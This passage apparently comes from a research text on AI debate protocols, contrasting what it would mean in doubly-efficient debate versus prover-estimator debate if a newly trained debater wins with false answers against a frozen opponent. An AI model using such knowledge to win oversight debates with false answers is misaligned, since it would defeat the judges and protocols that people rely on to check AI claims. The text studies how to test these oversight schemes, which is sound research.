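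The same result would mean different things in the two main protocols. In doubly-efficient debate, a new Alice who wins with false answers more often than the limit s allows would show that the frozen Bob has not learned the prescribed strategy or that the judge is making mistakes. In prover-estimator debate, her success would not contradict the theorem. The researchers would have to train another Bob against her and see whether her gain disappears.
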